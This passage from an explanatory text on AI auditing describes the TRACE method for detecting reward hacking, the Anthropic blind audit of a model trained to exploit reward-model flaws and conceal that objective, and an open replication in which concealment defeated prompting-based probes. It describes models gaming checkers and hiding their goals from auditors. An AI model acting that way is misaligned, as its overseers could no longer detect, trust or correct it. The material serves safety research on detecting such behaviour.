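The researchers tested the method by planting flaws in the training of Qwen2.5 models. In mathematics, they either disguised the correct answer as a problem number or let the checker accept any negative number. In coding, they included a solution in the prompt or rewarded any program that contained the word "else". They labelled an answer as cheating if it failed after they replaced the hint with a wrong one or removed the flaw from the checker.

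They compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning. In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, the prompts contained leaked answers:

| Task | F1, TRACE | F1, model that reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nearly 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Coding | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

The flaw that accepted negative numbers shows why reading a model's reasoning can miss cheating. The model wrote ordinary reasoning and added a minus sign to its final answer. TRACE caught this because the model already gave negative answers when the researchers cut its reasoning short. Neither reasoning length nor divergence from the starting policy separated models that cheated from those that didn't, which is further evidence that divergence is a poor warning sign.

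TRACE does not work if the model stops reasoning altogether. This happened with the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the "else" experiment, which the researchers left out of the results. The test also relies on cheating being easier than the task, so it might miss an exploit that takes as much work as the task, such as tampering with a complicated test program. A model that has honestly become much better at a task may also need less reasoning, which could raise a false alarm. The honest models' scores stayed flat in these experiments, but the training may have been too short or the problems too hard to produce this effect.

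### Audits of a model with a hidden objective

The tests so far each look for one kind of misbehaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, examined whether auditors could find a model's objective without knowing what to look for. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models favour, even when it knew users would not want it.

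The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 flaws in reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, for example, and penalise advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide its objective when questioned.

The researchers used the other five flaws to check what the model had learned. A model that had only picked up 47 habits would have ignored them, but this one exploited them too. It also exploited new flaws described in a news article in the prompt, and did so more often than it followed the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, when the article described those instead. Models trained the same way but without the invented documents behaved this way much less.

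#### Which teams succeeded

Four teams then audited the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. To succeed, a team had to explain how the model's beliefs about reward models led to its odd habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem, and list more than 90 per cent of the flaws.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the key discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Succeeded |
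| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Could only send prompts to the model | More than 70 | Failed |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret from the texts that activate them most. The only researcher on team 1 entered a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour, looked at the active features and found one linked to the invented documents. Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's private notes and let the model continue, which produced mentions of reward models and an "Oxford study". The team was about to search for the more useful terms when it found the documents by searching for an invented name that happened to appear in both sets of data, a shortcut that would be unlikely to work in a real audit.

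Team 4 found fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. It had no access to the training data, so it couldn't rule out the simplest explanation, that developers had directly trained the model to have each behaviour. The data would have shown that they hadn't.

The results strongly support giving auditors the training data, but the data made this audit unusually easy. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts stated the flaws outright, and in a real system nobody may have written the flaw down. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary search by meaning, with team 1's sentence as the query, ranked one of these documents 20th. The autoencoder was therefore not essential to that team's success, though it also worked on examples of the behaviour itself, where the search usually failed. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so the hours they took are weak evidence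 about which tool is best.

#### The replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Their version also exploited flaws they had held out of its training, and it hid its objective better than the original did.

In the original study, prompts that asked for text from outside the assistant's usual role sometimes worked. Asking the model to complete a description of the assistant's strange behaviour revealed the flaws in 11.4 per cent of samples, and asking it to write the user's side of the conversation did so in 1.2 per cent. In the replication, both methods worked before the model learned to conceal its objective and almost never worked afterwards. An automated questioner also failed, even when it already knew the hidden objective. An auditor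 should therefore not treat a denial as evidence, and prompting alone is likely to fail more often as models become better at concealment.

The replication found one autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited many different flaws, although nobody had trained the autoencoder on this model or the invented documents. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind audit, so it is unclear whether someone who didn't know the answer would have noticed the feature.

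### Choosing what to audit

If developers have frozen a policy and will run it only in conditions like those in the test, errors in its reward can do no further harm. The auditor should then focus on the policy, especially on rare states with serious consequences.

The reward needs a separate audit if anyone will optimise it again, whether to train the policy further, adapt it to a new environment or train another agent. Good behaviour so far is weak evidence of how a policy will behave after more optimisation. Before training, only the reward can be audited, and problems are easiest to fix then.

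Language models need audits of both the reward and the trained policy, even if developers never use the reward again. In the Anthropic experiment, the reward in the final stage of training neither encouraged nor discouraged exploiting the five held-out flaws. An audit of that reward would have found no reason for the model to exploit them, because the behaviour came from combining the reward with what the model had read earlier.

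The results of each audit also show where to look in the other. If a reward model gives too much credit to confident answers, the auditor should test the policy on questions the policy can't answer. If the policy ranks actions in the wrong order in some state, the auditor should add transitions from that state to the coverage distribution and compare the rewards there. If the reward is correct on those transitions, that suggests a training problem. Otherwise, the reward needs fixing before anyone trains on it again.
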